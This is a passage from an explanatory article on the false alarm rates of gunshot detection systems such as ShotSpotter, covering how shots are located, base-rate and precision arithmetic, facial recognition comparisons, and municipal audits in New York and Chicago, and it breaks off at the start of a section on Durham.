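# False alarm rates in gunshot detection, and what they mean for AI that acts on sensor alerts

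## How does a gunshot detector turn a noise into a police response?

A gunshot detection network consists of microphones spread over part of a city and software that classifies loud sounds and locates their sources. When a sound resembles gunfire, police receive an alert that it was probably a gunshot, and officers drive to the spot. SoundThinking, a California company, runs the best-known network, ShotSpotter, and charges cities by the square mile. City auditors have compared thousands of these alerts with what officers found on arrival. This makes gunshot detection one of the best-documented cases of a machine classifier whose output sends armed people somewhere, and the record matters for any AI system that acts on sensor data.

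Cities buy these networks because residents rarely report gunfire. In the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025), a paper asking the city council to renew ShotSpotter, police reported that 12% of city dwellers nationally call when they hear shots, and that only about 11% of Sacramento's own alerts in 2024 came with a call from the public. The second figure is weaker evidence of underreporting than it looks, because many of the alerts may have been for noises that weren't gunfire, which few people would have called about.

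### Finding the sound

Suppose a gun goes off at an unknown place and an unknown moment. Sound covers roughly 340 metres a second, so the nearest microphone picks up the bang first. One arrival time gives no distance, because nobody knows when the shot happened. Two arrival times do give something. If the bang reaches one microphone half a second later than another, the source is about 170 metres farther from the first, and all the points that fit that difference form a curve across the map. A third microphone adds a second curve, and the shot lies where the curves cross. For each sensor *i*:

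tᵢ = t₀ + dᵢ / c

Here tᵢ is the arrival time at that sensor, t₀ is the time of the shot, dᵢ is the distance from the shot to the sensor, and c is the speed of sound. The unknowns are t₀ and the two map coordinates of the shot, so the calculation needs at least three sensors. Extra sensors resolve cases where the curves cross twice and help identify bad readings.

Engineers call this multilateration. ShotSpotter combines it with triangulation, which uses angles. A sensor that registers the direction of a sound gives a line on the map, and the lines from two sensors cross at the source. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, describes both methods using the company's published material.

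Buildings block and reflect sound, which makes gunshots harder to locate on real streets than on a map. In its Sacramento contract, SoundThinking commits to detecting 90% of outdoor, unsuppressed gunfire above .25 calibre and locating it within 25 metres. Sound travels 25 metres in about seven hundredths of a second, so the timing has to be precise. The commitment doesn't cover shots fired from a doorway or car window. It also doesn't guarantee 90% detection at any particular street corner, because the figure applies to the coverage area as a whole.

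### Deciding whether it was a gun

Once enough sensors have picked up the same bang to locate it, software classifies the sound. Fireworks are an obvious source of error because, like gunshots, they make a short, sharp noise that carries a long way.

With ShotSpotter, the audio then goes to SoundThinking's Incident Review Center, where an employee listens to it. The reviewer also looks at the shape of the sound wave, how many sensors picked it up, how well the pulses line up and the direction of the sound. The reviewer can uphold or overturn the software's classification. SoundThinking aims to finish 90% of these reviews in under 60 seconds.

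If the reviewer is confident that the sound was gunfire, police get a gunfire alert. If the reviewer thinks it probably wasn't, they get nothing, though they can look the incident up later. What happens in the middle is more surprising. A reviewer who can't tell still sends an alert, with the label "probable gunfire", to the same dispatch centre, patrol cars and phones. So an alert doesn't mean that somebody was sure. The threshold, the level of certainty at which the system raises an alert, is low enough that "I don't know" clears it. (How well reviewers judge sounds in the first place is a separate matter.)

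Sacramento's police told the council that an employee manually reviews all activations, but the contract attached to the same paper makes an exception. Around New Year's Eve and Independence Day, SoundThinking switches on a "fireworks suppression mode", in which the software sets aside whatever it classifies as fireworks and no reviewer hears it. Automatic dismissals also happen at other times of year. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, issued in 2024, counts among ShotSpotter's errors real shootings that the system dismissed automatically. The software can therefore withhold an alert on its own, although a person has to agree before ShotSpotter sends one.

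Other products have a person review alerts at a different stage, or not at all. Sacramento's police found only one competitor with a comparable system, which would have used AI alone to identify shots and sent the results straight to police. They saw this as a disadvantage because they thought ShotSpotter's human reviewers made false alerts less likely. They also expected the competitor's system to classify sounds unreliably for about three months after installation. The paper does not name the competitor or link it to Flock Safety, a company better known for licence-plate cameras that also sells audio detection.

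Phoenix uses FireFLY, made by Crime Gun Intelligence Technologies. According to Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, FireFLY classifies sounds by machine learning and gives police the audio in near-real time. Police can then check the classification themselves if someone listens to the recording. ZeroEyes scans camera footage for visible guns and doesn't use sound. Its own staff verify each image before an alert goes out, according to Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026).

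It is unclear whether SoundThinking has automated more of its review in 2026. On the company's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), held in March, chief executive Ralph Clark reported "some positive benefits" from agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and said he expected it to make the company much more productive. He was talking about efficiency across a staff of more than 300 and didn't connect his remarks to the reviewers. The contract that Sacramento's council considered runs to 2030 and still has a person review sounds before an alert goes out.

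The company has a motive to cut costs. In August SoundThinking (2026) lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $109–111 million to $99–100 million. By late September there was a proposal for Transom Capital Group to buy it, according to Ademi LLP's *SSTI SHAREHOLDER ALERT* (2026), a law firm's notice to investors. A listening room staffed around the clock is an obvious place to save money. But that is a guess based on incentives, and it is still unclear whether software has taken over any more of the reviewers' work this year.

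### From alert to arrival

The alert is a dot on a map with the nearest address, sometimes with a note that the gunfire sounded automatic. In New York, it goes to the police department's Operations Division, which sends it to the right precinct and to officers' phones. Police can also view footage from nearby cameras.

When Chicago used ShotSpotter, alerts went through more steps. An analyst in a district support centre watched for alerts and reported each one to the city's emergency management office, which logged it and dispatched a unit. Officers with the app on their phones could drive straight to the location without waiting to be dispatched.

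The New York auditors timed each step for 943 alerts in June 2023. On average, it took 43 seconds from the sound to the alert, 50 seconds from the alert to dispatch, and 3 minutes from dispatch to the arrival of the first unit, for a total of 4 minutes 33 seconds. The New York City Comptroller gives the response time as 3 minutes 50 seconds because it counts from when police receive the alert.

SoundThinking's contract leaves a second decision, whether to send anyone, entirely to the customer. That decision was close to automatic in both cities. A Chicago police order called for "an immediate dispatch", and New York sent officers to all 940 of that month's alerts, not counting duplicates the auditors removed. The reviewer, who worked within those first 43 seconds, was in effect the last person who could prevent a dispatch if they doubted an alert.

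### What police record and what really happened

After officers have checked the area, the alert falls into one of three groups. It is a *confirmed alert* if police recorded evidence of a shooting, such as casings on the pavement. It is an *unconfirmed alert* if they found no evidence either way, for example because the street was empty and no one had heard anything. It is an *unfounded alert* if they traced the sound to something other than gunfire, such as firecrackers.

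These terms describe what police found, whereas a *false alarm* is an alert when no gun was fired. If a car backfires and drives off, the network reports gunfire, and officers find an empty street, the alert is unconfirmed and a false alarm. If someone fires a revolver into the air, which leaves no casings on the ground, and walks away, the alert is also unconfirmed, but it was correct. It is therefore a mistake to count all unconfirmed alerts as false alarms or to count them all as gunfire.

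A confirmed alert can still be false. New York's police accept a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirming evidence, so if a firework sets off an alert and a neighbour also mistakes it for a gunshot, their call can confirm the false alert.

A *miss* is real gunfire that produced no alert. For example, a resident calls 911 and officers find a wounded person inside the coverage area, but the network sent no alert. New York's contract calls a miss a "missed incident" if the system never detected the shot, and a "false negative" if the system detected it but the software or the reviewer dismissed the sound. Manhattan had 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives in February 2022. Police learn about a miss only when somebody else tells them about the shooting, so gunfire that neither the network nor any resident reports is not counted.

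### Which responses can be undone

The harm from a false alarm depends on how people or machines respond to it. An *irreversible action* causes harm that nobody can repair if the alert is false.

Sending a patrol car is one of the easiest police actions to reverse. If a dispatcher sees on camera that the noise came from fireworks, they can radio the car to turn around, and the two officers lose only a few minutes. Firing a weapon is at the other extreme, because no later correction can help a person who has been shot.

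Most of the difficult cases are somewhere in between. An officer who searches a passer-by near the dot on the map can stop and apologise, but can't undo the search, and the passer-by will remember it. An arrest is harder to undo. A court can release the person, clear the record and award money, but it can't give back the night in a cell, or necessarily the job that the person lost by missing a shift. The damage from an arrest grows with time, so it matters a lot how quickly somebody notices the error.

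Some actions that seem safe to automate because they can be reversed may still do lasting harm, so it would be too simple to automate all of them. A patrol car can turn around, but until it does, it is carrying armed officers towards a place where they expect a gunman, and that expectation will shape what they do on arrival. Waiting for a second check can also do lasting harm, because if the alert was right, someone may be bleeding while help is delayed.

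### Where the networks are in late 2026

In March SoundThinking said that ShotSpotter had more than 170 customers and covered over 1,100 square miles. It had gone live in ten new cities and at two universities during 2025. New York had kept its three-year agreement intact in the latest budget framework. The city's network had more than 2,000 sensors at the time of the comptroller's audit. The company also has deployments in Niterói, Brazil, and in Uruguay and South Africa.

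American city councils keep renewing their gunshot detection contracts, sometimes narrowly. Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June to keep ShotSpotter for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Phoenix's council voted 8–1 on December 2 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years. According to Buchanan, that money pays for a subscription to FireFLY, and the police department already owns the 291 sensors.

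Other cities were still deciding whether to keep ShotSpotter. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the microphones were still on in August, after the contract had expired, and the city had resumed talks with SoundThinking, according to *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all* (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026). In October, Springfield, Illinois, was considering a three-year, $1.1 million renewal, according to *City Council to weigh ShotSpotter renewal* (Gardner Lara, 2026).

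Chicago, once ShotSpotter's largest customer, has had no gunshot detection network since Mayor Brandon Johnson shut it down in 2024. In a November referendum, more than 72% of voters backed bringing the technology back. The city plans a trial of several technologies, which Focal News expected early next year at the soonest. Lum (2026) reported in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* that on November 18 the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay.

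## Why can an accurate detector raise mostly false alarms?

A detector that classified 95% of Chicago's loud sounds correctly could still raise mostly false alarms. Gunshots are rare among those sounds, so even if the detector mistakes only a small percentage of the harmless ones for gunfire, those mistakes can outnumber the real shots.

*Precision* is the share of alerts that are real, which is what matters to an officer responding to one. It depends on three other quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all sounds examined that are gunfire, *sensitivity* is the share of real gunshots that the detector reports, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless sounds that it wrongly reports. A manufacturer can measure sensitivity and the false positive rate by playing recordings of known gunshots and firecrackers, but this test can't measure the base rate, so it can't determine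 precision on its own.

### A thousand loud sounds

In an invented district, microphones pick up 1,000 loud sounds, of which 10 are gunshots. The detector reports 95% of gunshots (its sensitivity) and 5% of other sounds (its false positive rate). On average, it reports 9.5 of the 10 gunshots and 49.5 of the 990 other sounds, so police get 59 alerts. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 9.5 / 59, or 16%, so about five alerts in six are false.

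The same steps work for any numbers:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the false positive rate. The numerator is the true alerts as a share of all sounds, and the denominator adds the false alerts. This is Bayes's rule, a theorem for reversing a conditional probability. The detector alerts on 95% of gunshots, but only 16% of its alerts are for gunshots. People easily confuse these two percentages, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

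Catching all 10 gunshots would raise this detector's precision only from 16% to 17%. Cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision to 66%, because the 990 harmless sounds would then produce only about 5 false alerts. But if only 1 sound in 1,000 were a gunshot, the improved detector's precision would fall back to 16%, because the tenfold drop in the share of gunshots would offset the tenfold drop in the false positive rate.

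### The same sum in odds

There is a quicker way to do this, using odds. In the first case the district has 10 gunshots to 990 other sounds, so before any alert the odds that a sound is gunfire are 1/99. A gunshot sets off an alert 95% of the time and a harmless sound 5% of the time, so an alert is 19 times as likely after a gunshot. That number, sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiply the two:

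1/99 × 19 = 19/99

For every 19 real alerts there are 99 false ones, and 19 / (19 + 99) is 16% again.

An alert is more likely true than false only if the detector's likelihood ratio is greater than the odds against gunfire, here 99 to 1. The first detector's ratio of 19 is far too low, but the improved detector's ratio of 190 is high enough.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose a neighbour also calls 911, and among sounds that have already set off an alert, such calls are ten times as likely after gunfire as after anything else. The odds of gunfire become 190 to 99, a probability of 66%. The restriction to sounds that have already set off an alert matters because a firecracker that fooled the software probably sounds like a gun. It may well fool the neighbour too, and then the call multiplies the odds by much less than ten. ShotSpotter's reviewers have a similar problem,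 because they listen to the same recording that the software has just classified.

### What one accuracy figure hides

Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a detector gets right. The first invented detector gets 950 of its 1,000 sounds right (9.5 gunshots and 940.5 harmless noises), so it is 95% accurate. If it were unplugged and never raised an alert, it would be 99% accurate, because 990 of the sounds weren't gunfire, but it would be useless because it would miss every gunshot. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about predicting rare events in general.

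An error rate can mislead just as badly if nobody specifies what it is a share of. Police in London use live facial recognition to compare faces passing street cameras with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of them false. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the police calculate the error rate by dividing false alerts by all faces scanned, which gave 0.081% for that day. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 87.5%.

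Both percentages are correct. The first is a false positive rate, the chance that a passer-by is wrongly flagged. An officer who receives an alert needs to know the second.

The choice of metric can also change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images and calculated their precision for a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. One detector had a precision of 57%, while a combination of several detectors had only 13% because its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

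Courts face a similar problem with software that estimates whether a defendant will commit violence. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the main validation studies of such tools typically report how well the tool ranks people by risk and rarely report precision at the cut-off courts use. A ranking score doesn't change with the base rate, so a tool can score well even when most of its warnings are false.

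### Three places, one device

As before, the improved detector, with its likelihood ratio of 190, has a precision of 16% in a quiet district where 1 loud sound in 1,000 is a gunshot. In a violent district where 1 loud sound in 20 is a gunshot (also an invented figure), the odds that an alarm from the same detector is real are 1/19 × 190, or 10 to 1, so its precision is 91%.

Suppose people in the original district, with its 10 gunshots in 1,000 sounds, also set off 9,000 firecrackers one night. Firecrackers are harder to tell from gunfire than slamming doors are, so the detector might wrongly report 2% of them. That would add 180 false alarms to the usual 5 and cut precision from 66% to about 5%. Some people also fire guns into the air on such nights, which would raise precision slightly.

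This is presumably why SoundThinking has a fireworks suppression mode, which holds back many false alarms. The mode also causes the system to miss any gunshot that the software mistakes for a firework.

A city therefore can't assume that its detector will be as precise as another city's, or equally precise in all of its own neighbourhoods. If a network starts on the most violent blocks and then spreads to calmer ones, its overall precision should fall, even if the new microphones work as well as the old ones.

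### An early warning from computer security

The same arithmetic applies to software that reads a computer system's logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) used the example of a hypothetical small site with a couple of dozen users. Each day the site generates a million log records and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. So only about 2 records in 100,000 are evidence of an attack.

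Even if a detector at this site catches every attack, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. (In odds, 2/100,000 × 100,000 is 2 to 1.) If it catches only 70% of attacks at that false positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it catches every attack with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which would sound excellent to most buyers, only about 2% of its alarms are real, with roughly 100 false alarms a day against two real ones.

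Axelsson concluded that the main limit on an intrusion detection system is how well it suppresses false alarms. In published tests, several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his target. A few came close, mostly ones that looked for known attack patterns, but he doubted that results from simulated traffic would carry over to real networks.

The argument is weakest on the base rate, which Axelsson assumed because hardly anyone had figures for real attacks. He also chose to count ten log records as one "event", and grouping them differently would have changed the false positive rate for the same alarms. Gunshot detection has the same problem. If only one microphone picks up a door slam, it's unclear whether that counts as a sound examined. Counting it lowers both the base rate and the false positive rate, but police get exactly the same alerts. A gunshot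 network's false positive rate therefore means little until somebody defines the denominator, whereas precision doesn't depend on that choice.

Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more logs without a matching rise in break-ins.

### Moving the threshold

The obvious remedy for false alarms is to make the detector harder to set off. Imagine that it scores each sound by its resemblance to gunfire and raises an alert above some threshold. For the 1,000 sounds with 10 gunshots, four settings might give these results (the figures are invented, and the second row is the original detector):

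| Threshold | Gunshots reported | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 198 | 5% |
| Low | 9.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| High | 7 | 3 | 5 | 58% |
| Very high | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 89% |

Going from the low setting to the high one spares police about 44 false alarms but misses 2.5 more shootings, which is around 18 false alarms avoided for each additional missed shooting. The next step avoids only 4.5 more false alarms and misses three more shootings, or 1.5 false alarms avoided per additional miss. As precision rises, avoiding each further false alarm means missing more shootings. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens in response to an alert.

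Engineers plot this trade-off as a curve, with sensitivity on one axis and the false positive rate on the other. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, so reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better detector or more evidence about each sound. At one end the detector reports everything, and at the other it reports nothing. Axelsson illustrates the first end with a rule that anything with a big red nose is a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) examines the other end, using a system that flags people who match enough suspicious attributes. It shows that false positives fall very fast as the required number of matches rises, but precision approaches 100% only as the system stops flagging anyone.

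ShotSpotter's practice of sending out its reviewers' "can't tell" cases buys fewer misses at the cost of more false alarms.

### A detector with few false alarms

A much smaller share of London's facial recognition alerts are false now than at Oxford Circus in 2020. The entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment, add up to about 4.65 million faces and 2,880 alerts between January and 16 October. The force confirmed 17 of the alerts as false, which puts precision at 99.4%. It lists about 50 others as true but unconfirmed, and a dozen or so have no classification. If all of these were also false, precision would be about 97%.

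Roughly one face in 1,600 in these crowds produced a correct alert, so people on the watchlist were probably about as rare as gunshots in the quiet invented district, where only 16% of the improved detector's alerts were correct. But London's false positive rate was about 1 in 270,000, more than a thousand times lower than the invented detector's and well within Axelsson's standard. Even when events are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be correct if its false positive rate is low enough.

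A strict threshold is part of the explanation. Mansfield (2023) tested the software for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. He sent volunteers through the crowds at real deployments and later ran the footage against a list that included them, so he knew whom the software should have recognised. At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers, with one false alert per 6,000 people for a watchlist of 10,000. At 0.64 or above, he found no false alerts. The Metropolitan Police set the threshold to 0.64 at every deployment in the 2026 log, and the false alert rate over millions of faces was tiny but not zero.

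The software has also improved. An earlier version recognised 72% of the people it should have and wrongly flagged about 1 passer-by in 1,000. The newer version did better on both measures, which no change of threshold could achieve. If 1 person in 1,600 is on the watchlist, precision is about 31% for the old version and 77% for the new one at a threshold of 0.6. The improvement also shows in the field. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, 95 of 96 alerts were false, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. At this year's carnival, the Metropolitan Police logged 221 alerts and confirmed one as false.

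The log doesn't record misses. If a wanted man walks past and the software doesn't recognise him, nobody finds out. Mansfield could count misses because he had planted the volunteers, and at a threshold of 0.6 the software missed 11% of them. A threshold of 0.64 can't miss fewer, and it may miss many more. London's 99.4% doesn't account for misses, so a system could reach that figure while failing to recognise most of the wanted people who walked past.

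An average false positive rate can also hide differences between groups. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the 10 people whom the London system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That is fair for 10 people, but Mansfield found a significant imbalance against black subjects at thresholds of 0.58 and below, so a lower threshold could produce more false alerts and spread them less evenly between groups.

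The base rate matters even for a detector this good. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, a high-crime part of south London, fixed cameras scanned 470,000 people and raised one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Police made more than 170 arrests during the pilot, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at London railway stations. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones (Big Brother Watch, 2026, *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*). By September they had scanned over 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

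So two trials of similar size each produced a single false alert. The Croydon trial also produced well over a hundred correct alerts, while the June trial at the stations produced no others. The difference could be because few of the commuters were on the watchlist, or because the system missed those who were. The published counts can't rule out the second explanation.

London's police can count false alerts from facial recognition because they can stop the person flagged and check who they are. Officers who follow a gunshot alert to an empty street can't check it this way, because the sound is over and there is nobody to ask.

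## What did audits of gunshot networks find?

Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after roughly one alert in ten in Chicago, and they confirmed about one in six in New York. Auditors, lawyers and reporters have produced many such figures since 2019, using different standards for what confirms an alert and dividing by different sets of alerts. The figures therefore don't measure the same thing, though people often quote them side by side.

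The goal of most of the audits is to measure the *confirmation rate*, the share of alerts that police confirmed. If the confirmations are correct, precision is at least that high and could be much higher.

### New York, month by month

The New York City Comptroller is an elected official who audits city agencies, including the police. The office's auditors used a spreadsheet in which the police department's Operations Division logs each ShotSpotter alert and what officers found. They examined eight months:

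| Month | Alerts | Confirmed | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 788 | 161 | 20% |
| September 2022 | 993 | 169 | 17% |
| January 2023 | 1,115 | 129 | 12% |
| February 2023 | 1,074 | 99 | 9% |
| March 2023 | 1,239 | 104 | 8% |
| April 2023 | 1,127 | 144 | 13% |
| May 2023 | 1,041 | 127 | 12% |
| June 2023 | 940 | 122 | 13% |
| All eight | 8,317 | 1,055 | 13% |

The auditors also split up the June 2023 alerts that police hadn't confirmed. Of the month's 940 alerts, 771 (82%) were unconfirmed and 47 (5%) were unfounded.

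The New York City Comptroller's office later misstated the period covered by its own total. In June 2024, its *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) reported 7,262 alerts without a confirmed shooting over eight months. In February 2025, its *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) gave the same 7,262 for a "six-month period". Eight months is correct, because the table lists 8,317 alerts and 1,055 confirmed shootings over all eight months, a difference of 7,262. January to June 2023 alone gives 5,811. AccessWDUN (2024), a news site, also reported eight months. Dividing the total by six months instead of eight makes the monthly figure a third too high.

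The 87% is the share of alerts that police didn't confirm, but in the 2025 release the comptroller, Brad Lander, spoke of "false positives" that send police to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". In the one month for which the auditors counted false alarms separately from other unconfirmed alerts, police had traced only 5% of alerts to a harmless source.

The eight months aren't a random sample either. The auditors picked July 2022 because ShotSpotter's contract performance score was lowest that month, and September because it was the most recent month available. When the confirmation rates came out at 20% and 17%, they added the first half of 2023. They warned that the results can't be projected to other periods.

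New York's standard for confirming an alert is generous. Police accept a gun, ballistic evidence, video, an eyewitness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call that reports the shooting. In June 2023, 89 of the 122 confirmed alerts had a 911 call. The other 33 must have had other support, but the New York City Comptroller doesn't report how many of the 89 rested on a call alone. So if calls didn't count, the month's confirmation rate would be between 3.5% and 13%. The police department objected that the measure is too strict because it leaves out evidence that turns up after officers have left, but the department doesn't track how often that happens.

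### A score that false alarms improve

The police preferred to judge ShotSpotter by the score in its contract, which has a target of 90%:

score = alerts / (alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

Both kinds of error in the denominator are misses. The alert count includes every alert ShotSpotter sends, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so a false alarm raises the score as much as a real detection does.

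In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts and missed 30 shootings that police knew of. Its score was 105 / 135, or 78%. Another 165 alerts that month, even if all were false, would have raised the score to 270 / 300, or 90%, enough to meet its target.

Nothing in the audit suggests that anyone did this deliberately. But the New York City Comptroller found that from January to June 2023, the score was above 90% in all five boroughs while the confirmation rate was lower than in either of the two months compared from 2022. Alerts had risen from about 890 a month to 1,090. A lower threshold would explain that rise but not the fall in confirmed alerts from 165 a month to 121, so something else probably changed too. There may have been fewer shootings, or officers may have searched less thoroughly. The comparison is also limited because it uses only two months of 2022.

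### Nine years of the same spreadsheet

A few months after the audit, Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organisation, published an analysis of the police spreadsheet covering March 2015 to August 2024, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. The spreadsheet contained 75,266 alerts, and police had confirmed 16.57% of them.

The group's public defenders represent people whom the police arrest, and it wanted the city to drop ShotSpotter, which is a reason to read its conclusions with care. But the police had classified the alerts, marking each one TRUE or FALSE in the spreadsheet. The comptroller's eight months, at 13%, were somewhat worse than the longer period as a whole.

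The label FALSE in this column can mislead, because it means that police didn't confirm the alert. It covers both alerts where officers found nothing and alerts set off by firecrackers. Brooklyn Defender Services explains this correctly in its report but elsewhere in it calls the alerts "largely false".

It also found that alerts rise by 200–250% around 4 July and by 175–375% around New Year's Eve, while the confirmation rate drops. We would expect that drop from the base-rate arithmetic if harmless bangs became more common, but it could also be because officers are busier on those nights and may spend less time looking for casings. If most of the extra alerts are fireworks, many fireworks are getting past ShotSpotter's fireworks suppression mode.

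Press coverage of the study introduced another denominator error. The Record's *Police records show ShotSpotter is wildly inaccurate in New York City* gives the sample as 62,000 alerts, of which police confirmed 16%. But 62,000 is the number of alerts that police did *not* confirm. Taking 16% of that number gives about 10,000 confirmed alerts, when the real number is about 12,500. Gizmodo correctly reported the total as more than 75,000.

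### Chicago's two percentages

The Chicago Office of Inspector General, the city's internal watchdog, began its own inquiry and published the results in August 2021. By then the city had already extended its ShotSpotter contract by two years. The office counted all the alerts that city dispatchers had sent officers to between January 2020 and May 2021, which came to 50,176. For 41,830 of them the dispatch database held an outcome, and 4,556 of those outcomes were crimes that probably involved a gun. That allows two calculations:

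4,556 / 50,176 = 9.1%

4,556 / 41,830 = 10.9%

The lower figure, 9.1%, is the share of all dispatches that ended with a recorded gun crime. The higher one, 10.9%, is the share among dispatches with any recorded outcome. Both are in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's report, but a sentence in its summary gives 9.1% alongside "4,556 of those 41,830", which is 10.9%. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024), which describes how six cities assessed the technology, repeats that sentence word for word.

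The gap between the percentages comes from the 8,346 alerts with no outcome. Officers are supposed to report one to the dispatchers, who enter a code, and the Inspector General doesn't say why so many are blank. To use 9.1% is to assume that not one of these alerts led to evidence of a gun crime. To use 10.9% is to assume that they were like the rest. (If every one of them had led to a gun crime, the rate would be 26%, but there's no reason to think so.)

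The database also contained 8,379 ShotSpotter records tagged "duplicate", meaning that dispatchers had linked them to an incident already in the system. The Inspector General kept nearly all of them because some matched reports of police stops, and the office wanted to know what followed each alert, even if two alerts concerned the same shooting.

Without the duplicates, between 41,797 and 41,968 alerts would remain, and 41,830 alerts have a recorded outcome. The match could be a coincidence, but the simplest explanation is that the duplicates and the alerts with no outcome are mostly the same records. If two alerts belong to one incident, officers have only one outcome to report, so the second record stays blank. The Inspector General doesn't offer this explanation. If it is right, 10.9% is the better figure for how often an incident produced evidence, and 9.1% is too low because it counts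 some incidents twice.

Reporters at the Chicago television station ABC7 requested the dispatch data after police answering a ShotSpotter alert killed a 13-year-old, Adam Toledo, in March 2021. In *No crimes reported by Chicago police after 86% of ShotSpotter gunfire alerts*, Goudie, Markoff and colleagues (2021) counted 37,763 alerts since January 2020. The Inspector General's monthly totals had already passed 42,800 by the end of March 2021, so the reporters' data seem to have left out several thousand records. A file without the duplicates would be about that size. Of the reporters' alerts, 4,156 (11.0%) led to a report of a violent or gun-related crime, which is very close to the Inspector General's higher figure.

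The reporters also found a block beside a railway line where ShotSpotter had sent 23 alerts and police hadn't reported a single crime. The system may have mistaken train noise for gunfire, but chance could also explain the result. About 14% of alerts in the reporters' data led to a crime report, so a typical block with 23 alerts has about a 3% chance of producing no crime reports. In a city with hundreds of monitored blocks, reporters who look for the worst one will probably find something like this even if the trains have nothing to do with it.

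### What Chicago counted as a gun crime

Unlike New York's measure, the Chicago Inspector General's counted gun crimes, and a gun crime near an alert doesn't always mean that somebody fired. Its 4,556 cases include 1,622 of reckless firearm discharge and 1,131 of aggravated battery with a handgun, which fit an alert well. They also include more than 1,000 cases of unlawful use or possession of a weapon. An officer who answers a false alarm and finds a pistol in somebody's waistband would add a case to this count. The office also included all 242 homicides, although it knew that about a tenth of Chicago's homicides don't involve a gun.

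On the other hand, it left out 403 cases of criminal damage to vehicles and 363 of criminal damage to property. Some of this damage presumably came from bullets. Counting all of these cases would raise the rate among alerts with an outcome only from 10.9% to 12.7%.

Chicago's records also don't distinguish unconfirmed alerts from unfounded ones, whereas New York's did for June 2023. Officers closed 29,480 of the alerts, or 70% of all recorded outcomes, with a code that means "other police service". An officer could use that code after finding firecracker wrappers or nothing at all.

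The Inspector General's report describes all 50,176 alerts as "confirmed", meaning that ShotSpotter's own reviewers had approved them. A reader who took this to mean police confirmation would wrongly conclude that every alert from Chicago's network was correct.

### The lawyers' count and the company's reply

The MacArthur Justice Center, a public-interest law group, analysed this database before the Inspector General did. In May 2021 it filed its analysis in a Cook County court on behalf of several local nonprofits, which were supporting a criminal defendant's request for a hearing on whether ShotSpotter alerts are reliable. The group was arguing one side of a case and needed the alerts to look unreliable.

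The MacArthur Justice Center's *Research Findings* reports that 89% of ShotSpotter dispatches from July 2019 to mid-April 2021 led to no evidence of a gun crime. For the following year, the group put the share at 90.4%, or 31,640 dispatches. It calls these dispatches "unfounded", meaning that police closed them with a miscellaneous code. New York's auditors would probably call most of them unconfirmed.

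ShotSpotter's maker paid for a rebuttal, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021). Edgeworth used the same data and didn't dispute the arithmetic, but it objected to the outcome codes, which officers report from the scene and don't update if evidence surfaces later. Its best example was that only 49% of 911 calls about a person who had been shot had a code for a gun crime. So the codes miss a good deal of real gun violence, although some of the callers may have been mistaken.

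Edgeworth pointed out that the period included the pandemic, large protests and unusually high gun violence. But it also found that the share of alerts leading to a crime or gun report had stayed fairly stable while the number of dispatches jumped. This greatly weakens its objection to the period, at least as it applies to the percentage.

### Durham, where researchers counted the 911 calls too

The most informative numbers come from a small trial in Durham, North Carolina, which ran ShotSpotter in part of the city for a year from late 2022. Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice, which has a smaller stake in the contract than a police department or a defence lawyer, analysed the results. Philip Cook, an emeritus professor of public policy and economics, led the work, according to Smart Cities Dive.

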